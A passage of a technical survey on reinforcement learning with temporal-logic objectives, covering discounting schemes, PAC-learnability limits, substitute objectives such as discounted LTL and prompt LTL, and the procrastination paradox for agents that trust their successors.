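Here O is the expected number of accepting visits on a policy's failing runs, and "sup" is the least upper bound over all policies. The 2 appears because the proof allows for an error in both the best policy's return and the chosen policy's return. The bound also holds without the 2, because the error can only raise a return, so the proof needs to allow for it only in the chosen policy's return.

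If sup O is 10, the bound is 0.20 at γ = 0.99 and 0.02 at γ = 0.999. If sup O is 1,000, the bound at γ = 0.99 is 20, which is too large to constrain a probability. When O is large, discounting can also lead the agent to prefer a worse policy. Suppose one policy makes 100 backups and then breaks the system permanently, while another has a 60 per cent chance of making backups forever. At γ = 0.99 the first scores 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, and the second scores 0.60, so the agent prefers the policy that is certain to violate the requirement.

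Sup O can be infinite. Some policies then keep up the required behaviour for arbitrarily long before they fail, and Voloshin and colleagues remark that nobody could tell them from good ones "until the heat death of the universe". With finitely many states and actions, sup O is finite because only finitely many policies need comparing, but it may still be very large. If each backup has a 1 in 10,000 risk of permanent breakdown, O is about 10,000, and guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.01 requires γ = 0.9999995.

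Voloshin and colleagues also trained agents on five tasks, among them a grid world, a Pac-Man game and a simulated car. Because they know the automaton completely, they could reuse each recorded step as though the automaton had been in any other state. This clearly sped up learning in every task except driving. However, they compared eventual discounting with and without this reuse, but never with ordinary discounting. Outside small finite worlds they could not compute the satisfaction probability, so they judged the behaviour by looking at it. The case for eventual discounting itself therefore rests on the theorem.

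The same return appears three years earlier in Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*. They started from a different construction, in which every accepting step has a small chance, 1 − ζ, of sending the agent to a target state. A run with infinitely many accepting steps reaches the target with probability 1, so the agent can maximise its chance of reaching it. With ζ = 0.99, however, the agent needs 100 accepting steps on average before it receives its first reward. They therefore moved the reward to the accepting steps and let the run stop with probability 1 − ζ after each one. In expectation, this equals multiplying the weight of later rewards by ζ after each reward. They proved that for all ζ above some threshold below 1, the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability.

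### A tie between acting and waiting

Eventual discounting gives the agent no reason to hurry. As Jackermeier and Abate point out, every policy that is certain to reach the goal has the same return, however many steps it takes. This is faithful to a requirement that the goal be reached eventually, but it can mislead a learning agent.

An agent in the state "not yet" can either back up or wait. Backing up now is worth 1/(1 − γ), and so is waiting one step and then backing up, because the waiting step carries no discount. If the agent always picks the action with the highest estimated value and settles ties in favour of waiting, it waits forever and receives nothing. Experience doesn't correct its estimate of 1/(1 − γ), because the update target after each wait is a reward of 0 plus the undiscounted estimate for the same state, which equals the current estimate. With ordinary discounting, the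 target would be a little lower each time, and waiting would soon look worse than backing up.

Bozkurt and colleagues warn of the same problem in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. Without discounting, if all estimates start at 1, the algorithm can't lower any of them. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, trace the problem to the recursive equation that defines the values. If one of the discount factors is 1, as many earlier papers allow, the equation may have several solutions, only one of which is the true expected return. They restore uniqueness by requiring a value of 0 in any region that the agent never leaves and that contains no accepting state. Under the policy "always wait", the state "not yet" is such a region. Imposing this condition requires knowing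 which regions those are.

### Two linked discounts

Bozkurt and colleagues keep a slight discount on all steps. At an accepting state the agent receives 1 − γ_B and discounts by γ_B; at all other states it receives nothing and discounts by γ. As γ approaches 1, γ_B must approach 1 too, but so much more slowly that the ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to 0. The time between visits to accepting states then hardly affects the return. Bozkurt and colleagues proved that under these conditions the value of every state tends to the probability of satisfying the requirement from that state.

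The experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. With these values, the certain action in the gambling example is worth 0.999 and the gamble is worth α, so the agent gambles only if α, the chance of success, is above 99.9 per cent. The following table shows, for each method, the chance of success above which the agent takes a risk.

| Discounting | Short cut that saves 45 steps | Gamble for a reward at every step |
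|---|---|---|
| Every step, γ = 0.99 | 0.636 | 0.5025 |
| Every step, γ = 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.5003 |
| Eventual, any γ | 1 | 1 |
| Linked, γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 | 0.9996 | 0.9990 |

In one experiment, a robot had to reach a safe square and stay there without entering an unsafe one. It moved sideways by accident one time in five. The shortest route carried a 20 per cent risk of entering an unsafe square, and the trained robot took a longer route that almost surely avoided unsafe squares. Training took 100,000 episodes in a world with 80 combined states.

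A theorem about a limit doesn't specify which γ to use. Bozkurt and colleagues show that some threshold below 1 suffices, but their argument requires the error in the values to be less than half the smallest difference between any two policies' satisfaction probabilities. A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities won't know that difference.

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, try to give explicit values. They cap the reward at an accepting state at U, which plays the part of 1 − γ_B, and recommend

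U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C·N + D).

C is the expected number of accepting visits before a run fails for good, D is the expected number of non-accepting steps before the agent settles into a successful cycle, and N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits in that cycle. In the paper's example, an agent passes a gate that lets it through at random. C and D are about 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

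They describe these values as sufficient, but the bounds in their proof don't show this. At U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the bounds allow a policy that always fails to earn as much as 0.65 and one that always succeeds to earn as little as 0.36. At γ = 0.99, which they used in the experiments, the lower bound for the policy that always succeeds rises to 0.82. The recommendation also assumes that the best policy's satisfaction probability is about 0.5 higher than the next best policy's.

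When C and D are unknown, the proposed upper limit for both is the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability. This can be far too low. If an agent needs 20 successes in a row, each with probability one half, and every failure sends it back to the start, it takes about 2.1 million steps on average. The proposed limit is 42, which is 21 states divided by one half.

The experiments with the gate are more informative, because Shao and Kwiatkowska used a model checker, a program that verifies such properties, to compute the exact satisfaction probability of each trained policy. Training reached the best policy with γ = 0.995 or U = 0.01, without any loss of performance, but not with γ = 0.9 or U = 0.5. In that small world, choosing a slightly too high γ did no harm.

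### How close to 1 is close enough

The mathematician David Blackwell studied agents with γ close to 1 in 1962. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it has the highest return for every γ from some value up to 1. Blackwell proved that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the proof:

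1. For a fixed policy, the values of the states solve a system of linear equations in which γ appears as a coefficient. Each value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
2. The difference between the values of two policies is also such a ratio. Unless it is always zero, it is zero for only finitely many γ.
3. There are finitely many deterministic policies to compare, so there is a largest γ below 1 at which any two of them change places. Above it, the ranking never changes again.

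Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as a value such that, for any discount factor γ above it, every optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. When the only policies are the safe route and the short cut, this value is 0.992.

Blackwell optimality is defined in terms of the reward, which may be the wrong one. In the gambling example with ordinary discounting and α above one half, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to gamble. For the agent that earned 1 per step until it finished a backup worth 50, the Blackwell-optimal policy is never to finish. A high γ helps only if a far-sighted agent with the same rewards would meet the requirement.

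Even with a suitable reward, the threshold may be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, give the strongest general bounds so far. They report that in some cases with n states, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold is of the order of 2 to the power n/3, or about a billion steps for 90 states.

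Their bounds depend on the number of states, the size of the largest reward and the common denominator of the transition probabilities. No bound is possible without some limit on that denominator, as the tape example shows. If the short cut succeeds with probability α, the threshold is the 45th root of α, and for α = 0.999999 the effective horizon has to be 45 million steps. However many attempts the agent makes, it can't rule out that α is even closer to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues observe that estimating the probabilities as frequencies in a dataset naturally gives a denominator. But the resulting threshold is for the estimated model, and the true environment may need a higher one.

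Choosing a γ very close to 1 to be safe would greatly increase the resources needed for learning. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, the resources needed by some methods that learn without a model grow with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies them by a thousand.

### What later work uses

Some recent work drops discounting. Kazemi and colleagues, for example, train agents to maximise average reward. Jackermeier and Abate went back to discounting every step. They acknowledge that this no longer guarantees the highest probability of meeting the requirement, but they want agents that finish quickly, even if they succeed slightly less often. Their system, DeepLTL, learns to carry out formulas that were not used in training. During training it receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence of goals and −1 for touching something forbidden, and either event ends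 the episode.

The experiments used γ = 0.94 in a small grid of letters, 0.98 in a flat world of coloured regions and 0.998 for a simulated robot. These values imply that an agent will risk a violation to finish sooner. If a violation would come at the same step as success, an agent with γ = 0.94 accepts a 23 per cent chance of a violation to save 10 steps. With γ = 0.998, it accepts a 9 per cent chance to save 100 steps.

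On 16 complex tasks that can be completed in a finite number of steps, DeepLTL succeeded in 86 to 100 per cent of episodes, usually in fewer steps than two earlier methods. Jackermeier and Abate describe how to combine DeepLTL with eventual discounting but leave testing the combination to future work, so it is unknown how many of the failures happened because the agent rushed.

One of their tests does rule out discounting as the explanation for a difference between methods, because all three methods were trained with the same discount factor, γ = 0.998. The simulated robot had to reach a green or a yellow region without first crossing a blue one, and then visit a magenta region. The layout made green the dangerous choice. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6 per cent of episodes, and the two earlier methods in 50.2 and 9.2 per cent. With the weakest method, the robot headed for green because the method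 ignored the ban on blue when choosing a target. An observer could easily mistake this for haste.

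## What finite experience can guarantee, and objectives that replace "eventually"

In the last section, the minimum γ always depended on the environment's transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't know. A better reward can't remove this dependence. In an unknown environment, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for "eventually p" after a number of steps fixed in advance. Some researchers therefore assume more knowledge of the environment, and others replace "eventually" with an objective that is easier to learn.

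### Probably approximately correct learning

An agent that learns from chance events can always be unlucky, so a realistic guarantee has to allow for some error. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, the user chooses a tolerance, ε, and an acceptable chance of failure, f. After N steps of experience, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − f, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the highest possible. N may grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/f and the numbers of states and actions. It must not depend on the transition probabilities, so the same N has to be enough in every environment of a given size.

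Such algorithms exist for discounted reward. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2022) proves that one exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it.

The requirement "back up within 1,000 steps" is finitary, because every run has either met or failed it by step 1,000. "Back up at some point" and "never delete the customer table" are not finitary, because a run with no backup or deletion so far could still have one later. Deadlines and permanent prohibitions are both formally safety requirements, but only deadlines can be learned with a PAC guarantee.

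### Two commands and a rare event

The proof that "eventually" can't be learned in this sense uses two environments that look the same for a long time. Suppose the database agent must issue command A or command B at every step. Each time it is issued, one command has a tiny probability δ of finishing a backup, and the other has the same probability of permanently destroying the database. Otherwise nothing happens. The backup command is A in world 1 and B in world 2. The agent knows neither δ nor which world it is in.

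1. Under any policy, a backup or a loss happens sooner or later. If it follows command A, the agent succeeds in world 1 and fails in world 2, and if it follows B, the reverse is true. The policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two worlds therefore add up to 1.
2. The best policy in each world has a satisfaction probability of 1. For any ε below 1/2, then, no single policy is good enough in both worlds.
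3. With probability at least (1 − δ)ᴺ, the agent sees neither a backup nor a loss in N steps. It then has no evidence about which world it is in, so in at least one of the worlds the algorithm returns a bad policy at least half the time.
4. The chance of failure in that world is at least (1 − δ)ᴺ/2. Keeping it at or below f requires N ≥ log(2f)/log(1 − δ).

With f = 0.05, the agent needs at least 2,302 steps if δ is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if δ is one in a million. Since δ can be smaller still, no N is enough for every environment.

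The proof depends on the irreversible loss. If the second command did nothing, the agent could alternate between A and B and be certain to make a backup in either world. When the objective is a prohibition, the same problem arises with only one dangerous command. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that must stay in a safe state forever. One of its two actions is harmless, and the other has a probability δ of taking it out of that state permanently. Again, the agent can't choose correctly until it has seen the rare event.

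A deadline makes such rare events matter less. If the backup has to finish within 1,000 steps and δ is one in a million, even the right command succeeds only about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that picks the wrong command still meets the guarantee, because no policy does well and the agent's success rate is within 0.001 of the best possible.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary. They label the states of a similar pair of worlds so that the formula holds exactly when the agent reaches the good outcome. They also ran several existing algorithms on the two-command example, with δ between 0.1 and 0.001. With the method of Bozkurt and colleagues, the chance of obtaining a nearly optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the agent gained experience, but smaller values of δ required more experience. A user who doesn't know δ can't tell whether the agent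 has had enough experience.

### Optimal from some unknown moment on

The theorem rules out a guarantee that takes effect at a known time, but an algorithm can still be certain to succeed eventually. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) gives such an algorithm for requirements of the form Fp. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that no transition probability is below 1/2ᵏ, and it uses 1/2ᵏ as both the tolerance and the acceptable chance of failure. Eventually the assumption becomes true, and the tolerance falls below the gap between the best policies and the next best. From then on, the chance that stage k fails to return an optimal policy is at most 1/2ᵏ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

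The agent can't tell whether a failure is its last, because that depends on the unknown transition probabilities. The guarantee itself has the form FGp ("from some moment on, the policy is optimal"), so no finite record of training can confirm or refute it.

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove that a simpler algorithm converges: Q-learning without a discount, which doesn't need to estimate the transition probabilities. On a standard set of test problems, a version that replays each episode backwards found the optimal value every time, with far less experience than the best earlier method. Their proof assumes that the agent can't postpone the end of the task forever. This excludes the tie between acting and waiting, which can trap an undiscounted agent.

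The database agent violates the assumption, since it can stay in the state "not yet" by waiting. Chang and Bansal point out that a standard construction converts any environment into one that satisfies the assumption. The construction merges each region in which the agent could stay forever into a single state and keeps only the actions that can lead out. For the database agent, this removes the option to wait. But in an unknown environment, someone first has to find those regions.

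### What extra knowledge restores

PAC guarantees become possible again if the user knows something about the environment's probabilities. Several algorithms require the smallest transition probability. In the two-command example, a user who knows that δ is at least one in a thousand can work out how many steps are enough.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a recurrence time instead. In a finite environment, an agent with a fixed policy ends up in a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The policy's ε-recurrence time, T, is the smallest number of steps in which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent visits every state in such a set twice. The environment's T is the largest value over all policies that choose actions based only on the current state. After T steps, the agent's behavior so far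 usually shows how it will behave forever.

The algorithm builds a model of the environment that treats every action the agent has tried fewer than k times as certain to succeed, which makes the agent try it. The agent runs the best policy in this optimistic model for T steps, updates the model and repeats. It stops when every action it could reach within T steps has been tried at least k times. With probability at least 1 − f, the resulting policy is within 6ε of the best.

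Perez and colleagues trained an agent to visit two squares repeatedly in a small grid while avoiding a trap. The problem had 12 combined states and four actions, with T = 19, ε = 0.05 and f = 0.1. With these values, their formula for k requires about 71 million trials of each action in each state. Training took about 40 minutes. The theorem guarantees only a satisfaction probability within 0.30 of the best possible, but every policy they observed was optimal, and they suggest that k may be larger than necessary.

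They also give an upper bound on T for users who know only the smallest transition probability. In the grid, that probability is 0.2 and the bound is about 22 billion steps. The true value is 19, so a guarantee based on this bound would be useless in practice.

Knowing a limit on the expected time to reach the goal lets us replace "eventually" with a more manageable deadline. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, a 2026 paper on games between two learning players, shows that if an optimal strategy needs at most L steps on average, a cut-off after 2(L + 1)/ε steps lowers the probability of success by at most ε/2. With L = 100 and ε = 0.1, a deadline of 2,020 steps lowers it by at most 5 percentage points.

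A designer who wrote the simulator can look up such numbers, but they are hard to obtain otherwise. Chang and Bansal call the smallest transition probability unobservable. Yang and colleagues mention a weaker alternative, in which the algorithm stops after a set time and reports the best ε it can prove, though that ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

### Discounted LTL

Another response is to change the requirement. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that an objective is PAC-learnable if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that for any tolerance there is a number of steps H such that two runs that agree for H steps differ in value by no more than the tolerance. Discounted reward meets this condition because rewards beyond a large enough H carry little weight. "Eventually p" does not meet it because, however large H is, p may first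 occur at step H + 1 in one run and never in the other.

Discounted LTL is designed to behave like discounted reward. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman proposed it for checking systems whose workings are known, and Alur and colleagues adapted it to learning. Instead of being true or false, a formula has a value between 0 and 1, which depends on a discount factor λ:

- F_λ p is worth λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and 0 if p never holds.
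- G_λ q is worth 1 − λⁿ if q first fails at step n, and 1 if q never fails.
- "Both" is worth the lower of the two values.

These values are higher when success comes earlier or failure comes later. For the backup tape from the last section, F_λ ranks the safe route and the short cut the same way as a discounted reward on arrival, so at λ = 0.99 the agent still takes the risky short cut. Under discounted LTL this is the right choice, because the requirement itself now favors early arrival.

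Prohibitions change even more. Suppose an agent keeps using a command that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the database at each step. It will eventually destroy the database with certainty, so under ordinary LTL the probability of satisfying "never destroy the database" is 0. Discounting with λ = 0.99 raises the formula's expected value to 0.9999. A command that can never destroy the database scores 1 in both cases, and the formula becomes learnable because discounting makes the two commands score almost the same.

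Discounting can also turn a contradiction into a schedule. Suppose an operator wants an old server to keep running always and also to shut down eventually, and the server can't restart. No run satisfies both requirements, so in ordinary LTL every policy is equally bad. In discounted LTL, a run that shuts the server down at step n is worth the lower of λⁿ and 1 − λⁿ. This is highest where the two are equal, at

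n = log 0.5 / log λ.

The best policy keeps the server running for about 69 steps before shutting it down when λ = 0.99, and for about 693 steps when λ = 0.999. The value is close to one half in both cases, and the length of the delay depends only on λ.

To follow such a policy, the agent has to count steps, so it needs more memory as λ approaches 1. Alur and colleagues prove that if the operators in a formula have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. If all the factors are the same, the formula can be represented by a finite reward machine, an automaton that gives the agent rewards as the automaton changes state. The discounted sum of those rewards equals the value of the formula, so any algorithm for discounted reward can learn the policy.

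For mixed discount factors, their PAC algorithm ignores everything after the first log ε / log λ steps, where λ is the largest factor. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.99, that is 459 steps. The agent's state must include the full history of the basic facts up to that point. Even a single fact that is true or false at each step has 2⁴⁵⁹ possible histories, so the algorithm is impractical, though it shows that learning is possible.

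### Average reward

The average reward of a policy is the long-run limit of its total reward divided by the number of steps. It fails the continuity test because the first million steps have no effect on it. According to *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), average reward isn't PAC-learnable in general. But it can represent LTL requirements exactly, which no discounted reward can do for all environments at once.

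The reward has to depend on the past. In that paper's example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward for a move doesn't depend on earlier moves, a car that stays away forever has the same average reward as one that visits once and then stays away. The paper's reward machine records the visit and gives a reward of 1 per step from then on, which makes visiting once better than never visiting. However, a car that waits ten years before its visit still has an average of 1.

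The same paper proves that reward machines can represent every ω-regular requirement, including every requirement expressible in LTL. An agent can learn optimal policies for them in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1.

Kazemi and colleagues instead train directly on average reward, for a narrower class of requirements. A requirement is called absolute liveness if some run satisfies it and every satisfying run still satisfies it after any finite stretch is added to the start. Of the four database requirements in the first section, Fp, GFp and FGp qualify, but the response requirement, G(p → Fq), doesn't. A run without requests or backups satisfies it, but adding one request at the start leaves that request unanswered forever.

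Kazemi and colleagues also assume that the environment is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. No mistake is then permanent, so the theory doesn't cover the lost tape or the destroyed database. In such an environment, the highest possible probability of satisfying an absolute liveness requirement is either 0 or 1. For Fp and GFp, this maximum is easy to achieve. If the environment has finitely many states, an agent that acts at random visits all of them infinitely often, and so makes infinitely many backups if backups are possible.

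An automaton can make an agent's mistake permanent even when the environment allows recovery. Take the requirement "from some moment on, the server is always up, or from some moment on, it is always down". If the agent commits to the first alternative in the automaton, it can't switch to the second. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that resets the automaton without changing the environment. Their reward machine gives a reward of 1 for each accepting step and a negative reward c for each reset. If c is low enough, the best policy resets only finitely often and meets the requirement with the highest possible probability. How low c must be depends on how frequently resets occur under policies that never stop resetting, which the designer doesn't know. In the experiments, −1 was enough for eight of ten tasks, and one task used −150.

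Kazemi and colleagues compared this average-reward method with the discounted methods of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues. In the first comparison, each agent learned from a single uninterrupted run. They tried 200 random settings for each method on each task, and trained each for 10 million steps. In many tasks, no setting worked for the discounted methods, while the average-reward method had some successes in every task.

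This doesn't show that discounting caused the failures, because the discounted methods also lacked the reset action. Kazemi and colleagues point out that without it, a single run may never explore all the relevant states. They did not report testing a discounted method with the reset action. In the second comparison, the discounted methods could restart in new episodes, and all methods then learned optimal policies. Average reward was fastest in three of the ten tasks, a discounted method in six, and one was a tie. Average reward was slowest on the two largest tasks.

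### Waits that grow forever

No finite delay lowers an average, so average reward gives the agent no reason to be prompt. If the agent also earns reward for other work, it may have a reason to wait longer. Suppose the database agent earns 1 for every step it spends serving customers, and each backup takes two steps without reward. The operator requires backups to keep finishing, GFp, and wants as much customer service as possible. An agent that serves customers for k steps between backups earns an average of k/(k + 2) per step, so a longer wait always earns a higher average. The average is 0.99 for k = 198 and 0.999 for k = 1,998.

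Kazemi and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the best policy may need unlimited memory. An agent that makes each wait longer than the last has an average of 1 and still makes infinitely many backups. They obtain such policies with a reward machine that interrupts the agent with a small probability β at each step and withholds full reward until the agent has reached an accepting step. With a fixed β, the agent comes close to the highest average. If β shrinks towards zero over time, the average reaches its maximum and the waits grow without limit, which the requirement still allows.

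### Finite traces

A designer can avoid infinite runs by fixing the length of each run and interpreting the formula on that finite run. The usual logic for this is LTLf, which has the same operators as LTL. With a fixed length, every formula is finitary and therefore PAC-learnable, and finite automata are enough to check it.

However, some requirements lose their meaning in finite runs. As Alur and colleagues note, GFp and FGp both come to mean that p holds at the last step. GFp requires that, for every step, p holds at that step or a later one. No step follows the last, so p must hold there, and this also satisfies the requirement for all earlier steps. FGp requires p to hold from some step through the end, and that step can be the last one. In a run of 1,000 steps, an agent can therefore meet "backups keep finishing" by finishing a single backup at step 1,000.

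On a finite trace, Fp ("eventually p") requires p to hold at some point before the run ends. The response requirement gives every request that same deadline, so the agent can leave them all until the end. This is reasonable if the task ends there. If a time limit cuts off a task that would otherwise continue, the finite-trace formula expresses a different requirement from the one the operator had in mind.

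The length of a run must also be fixed in advance. If it can end at any time, an LTLf formula becomes a requirement to reach a suitable end state eventually, and the impossibility result applies again.

### Prompt LTL

In 2007, Orna Kupferman, Nir Piterman and Moshe Vardi introduced prompt LTL, which adds a "prompt eventually" operator to exclude waits that grow forever. A system meets a formula with this operator if some number k exists such that every wait, in every run, lasts at most k steps. The user doesn't have to choose k. The agent that serves customers for 198 steps between backups meets the prompt version of GFp, but the agent whose waits keep growing does not.

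The bound can still be very large, so a system that makes one backup every ten years also qualifies. If each attempt at a backup fails by chance one time in ten, an agent that tries at every step makes infinitely many backups with probability 1. But over an infinite run, the agent will at some point fail any given number of times in a row, so no k bounds all the waits.

Prompt LTL doesn't avoid the impossibility result either. Even with k known, "at most k steps between backups, forever" permanently prohibits longer gaps, so it isn't finitary. Only a bound on a single wait gives an ordinary deadline, which an agent can learn with a PAC guarantee.

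| Substitute | What it keeps | What it gives up | PAC guarantee in an unknown environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted LTL | The structure of LTL formulas, with a preference for early success | True-or-false meaning; late violations hardly count | Yes |
| Average reward | The exact requirement, for absolute liveness in communicating environments | Any penalty for a finite delay | No, only convergence in the limit |
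| LTLf with a fixed length | Fp, as a deadline | Everything after the end, and the difference between GFp and FGp | Yes |
| Prompt LTL | The requirement itself, with a bound on every wait | Tasks in which chance can make a wait arbitrarily long | No, if the waits recur forever |

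## The procrastination paradox in agents that trust their successors

An agent that trusts its successor can put off an act forever, even if it doesn't discount the future, gains nothing by waiting and knows exactly how its world works. Suppose the outcome is worth 1 if a certain button is ever pressed, no matter when, and 0 if it never is. At each step, the current agent either presses the button or leaves it to a successor, which may be a new program or the same program one step later.

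Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call the result the procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They study agents that can rewrite their own code, so they must judge their later versions as they would any other part of the world. Such an agent takes a default action unless it finds a proof that another action is at least as good. In the button problem, the default is to press the button.

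### The argument line by line

Every agent follows the same rule: hand over if you can prove that a later agent will press, and otherwise press. The agent at step 0 can reason as follows:

1. The agent at step 1 follows the rule, so it either presses or has a proof that some agent after it will press.
2. If it presses, the goal is met.
3. If it has a proof, then what it has proved is true, because its reasoning can be trusted. The goal is met in this case too.
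4. Either way, an agent presses at step 1 or later.
5. That is a proof that a later agent will press, so the rule permits handing over.

The agent at step 1 reasons the same way about step 2, and so on. Every agent has a proof that a later agent will press the button, but no agent ever presses it. Each proof relies only on the next proof, never on an actual press.

Hutter's lazy agents wait because a later reward is larger. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives another example, a store of utility that doubles at every step in return for fixed upkeep, which an agent with an endless horizon never opens. In the button problem, waiting brings no gain, but the agent still leaves the press to its successor because its rule allows an option that is only as good as pressing now.

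### Why the proofs are false

In mathematics, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. Peano arithmetic (PA), for example, is the usual theory of the whole numbers. One theory trusts another if, for every statement φ, the first proves "if the second theory proves φ, then φ".

No consistent theory that includes arithmetic can trust itself, in the sense of proving, for every statement φ, "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ". If φ is "0 = 1", this amounts to a proof of the theory's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Löb's theorem, from 1955, extends this result to every φ by showing that the theory proves "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ" only if it already proves φ. An agent that trusted its own theory could therefore prove anything, including that a terrible action is at least as good as the default.

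One way around this is to give each agent its own theory, T₀, T₁, T₂, …, where each theory trusts the next but not itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff constructed such a sequence in 2013. Fallenstein (2013) points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that their theories are consistent but unsound, meaning they prove false statements.

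Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that this defect is unavoidable in any infinite sequence of theories in which each trusts the next, provided that a program can list all their axioms. Yudkowsky presented their theorem in a note called *The Procrastination Paradox*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released the note after a workshop in December 2013, along with the other reports listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

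The button argument itself supplies a proof. Assume that agent n uses theory Tₙ and finds every proof that exists.

1. Work inside Tₙ, and suppose that agent n + 1 doesn't press. By the rule, Tₙ₊₁ then proves that an agent after n + 1 presses.
2. Since Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, it follows in Tₙ that an agent after n + 1 does press.
3. So whether or not agent n + 1 presses, some agent after n does. Tₙ proves this.
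4. The same holds for every n. Every agent therefore has the proof that lets it hand over, no agent presses, and every theory in the sequence has proved a falsehood.

A consistent theory can prove such a falsehood because "eventually" has no deadline. T₀ also proves that agent 0 doesn't press, that agent 1 doesn't press, and so on for each step, because the proof that lets each agent hand over is finite and can be checked in arithmetic. But a proof has finitely many lines, so it can't combine infinitely many of these results into "no agent ever presses". No proof in T₀ contradicts its false claim that a press will come, just as no finite log in the first section could refute "eventually".

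A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's theorems are true. The standard model of arithmetic contains only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In any model of T₀, an agent presses at some step, but that step can't be an ordinary number. The model must therefore contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, which makes it nonstandard. The theories in the sequence have only nonstandard models in this sense.

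PA has nonstandard models as well as the standard one. The lecture notes *Integers can be infinite* prove this by adding a new symbol, a, and, for each ordinary number, an axiom that a is not equal to that number. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and setting a to a large enough ordinary number satisfies those. So the enlarged theory is consistent, and in its models a is an infinite integer. As ProofWiki's *Existence of Non-Standard Models of Arithmetic* notes, no finite number of steps from zero reaches such an element.

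So when T₀ proves that an agent will eventually press the button, "eventually" refers to a step that a clock counting up from zero never reaches, and an operator who accepted the proof and waited for the press would wait forever.

### The same paradox with probabilities

The procrastination paradox can also affect agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic logic in 2013 to get around Löb's theorem, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox occurs there in almost the same form.

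The argument is simpler with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program consults the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes it as selecting a fixed point for players whose beliefs depend on each other's beliefs. At a fixed point, the oracle's answers are all consistent with one another.

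Let bₙ be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent n or a later agent presses. Agent n must press if bₙ₊₁ is below 1. If bₙ₊₁ is 1, pressing and waiting are equally good, so it may do either.

Suppose some bₙ were below 1. Then bₙ₊₁, which can't exceed bₙ, would also be below 1, so agent n would have to press. But that would make bₙ equal to 1, a contradiction. Every bₙ must therefore equal 1, which leaves every agent free to wait. If they all wait, the only remaining condition is that bₙ equal bₙ₊₁, which holds because both are 1. So the oracle can consistently give probability 1 to a press even if no agent ever presses.

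In other consistent solutions an agent does press the button, so this version shows only that the agents could wait forever. The learning agent that waited forever under eventual discounting faced a similar tie.

### Giving the chain an end

The simplest fix is to remove the agents' trust in their successors. If the agents use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, without assuming that its theorems are true, line 3 of the argument fails and the agent at step 0 presses. But that agent also can't justify handing over to an obviously safe successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares describe it as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox".

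An intermediate option is to have trust decrease with each handover. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let an agent using any higher theory trust the theory one level below. An agent that starts with T₇ can hand over to one with T₆, and so on down to T₀, whose agent can't justify another handover and therefore presses the button. This makes the chain well-founded, meaning that it must end, though the limit needn't be fixed at the start, since the first agent could let its successor choose it. The drawback is that each successor has a weaker theory, and an agent that starts with T₇ can justify only seven handovers this way.

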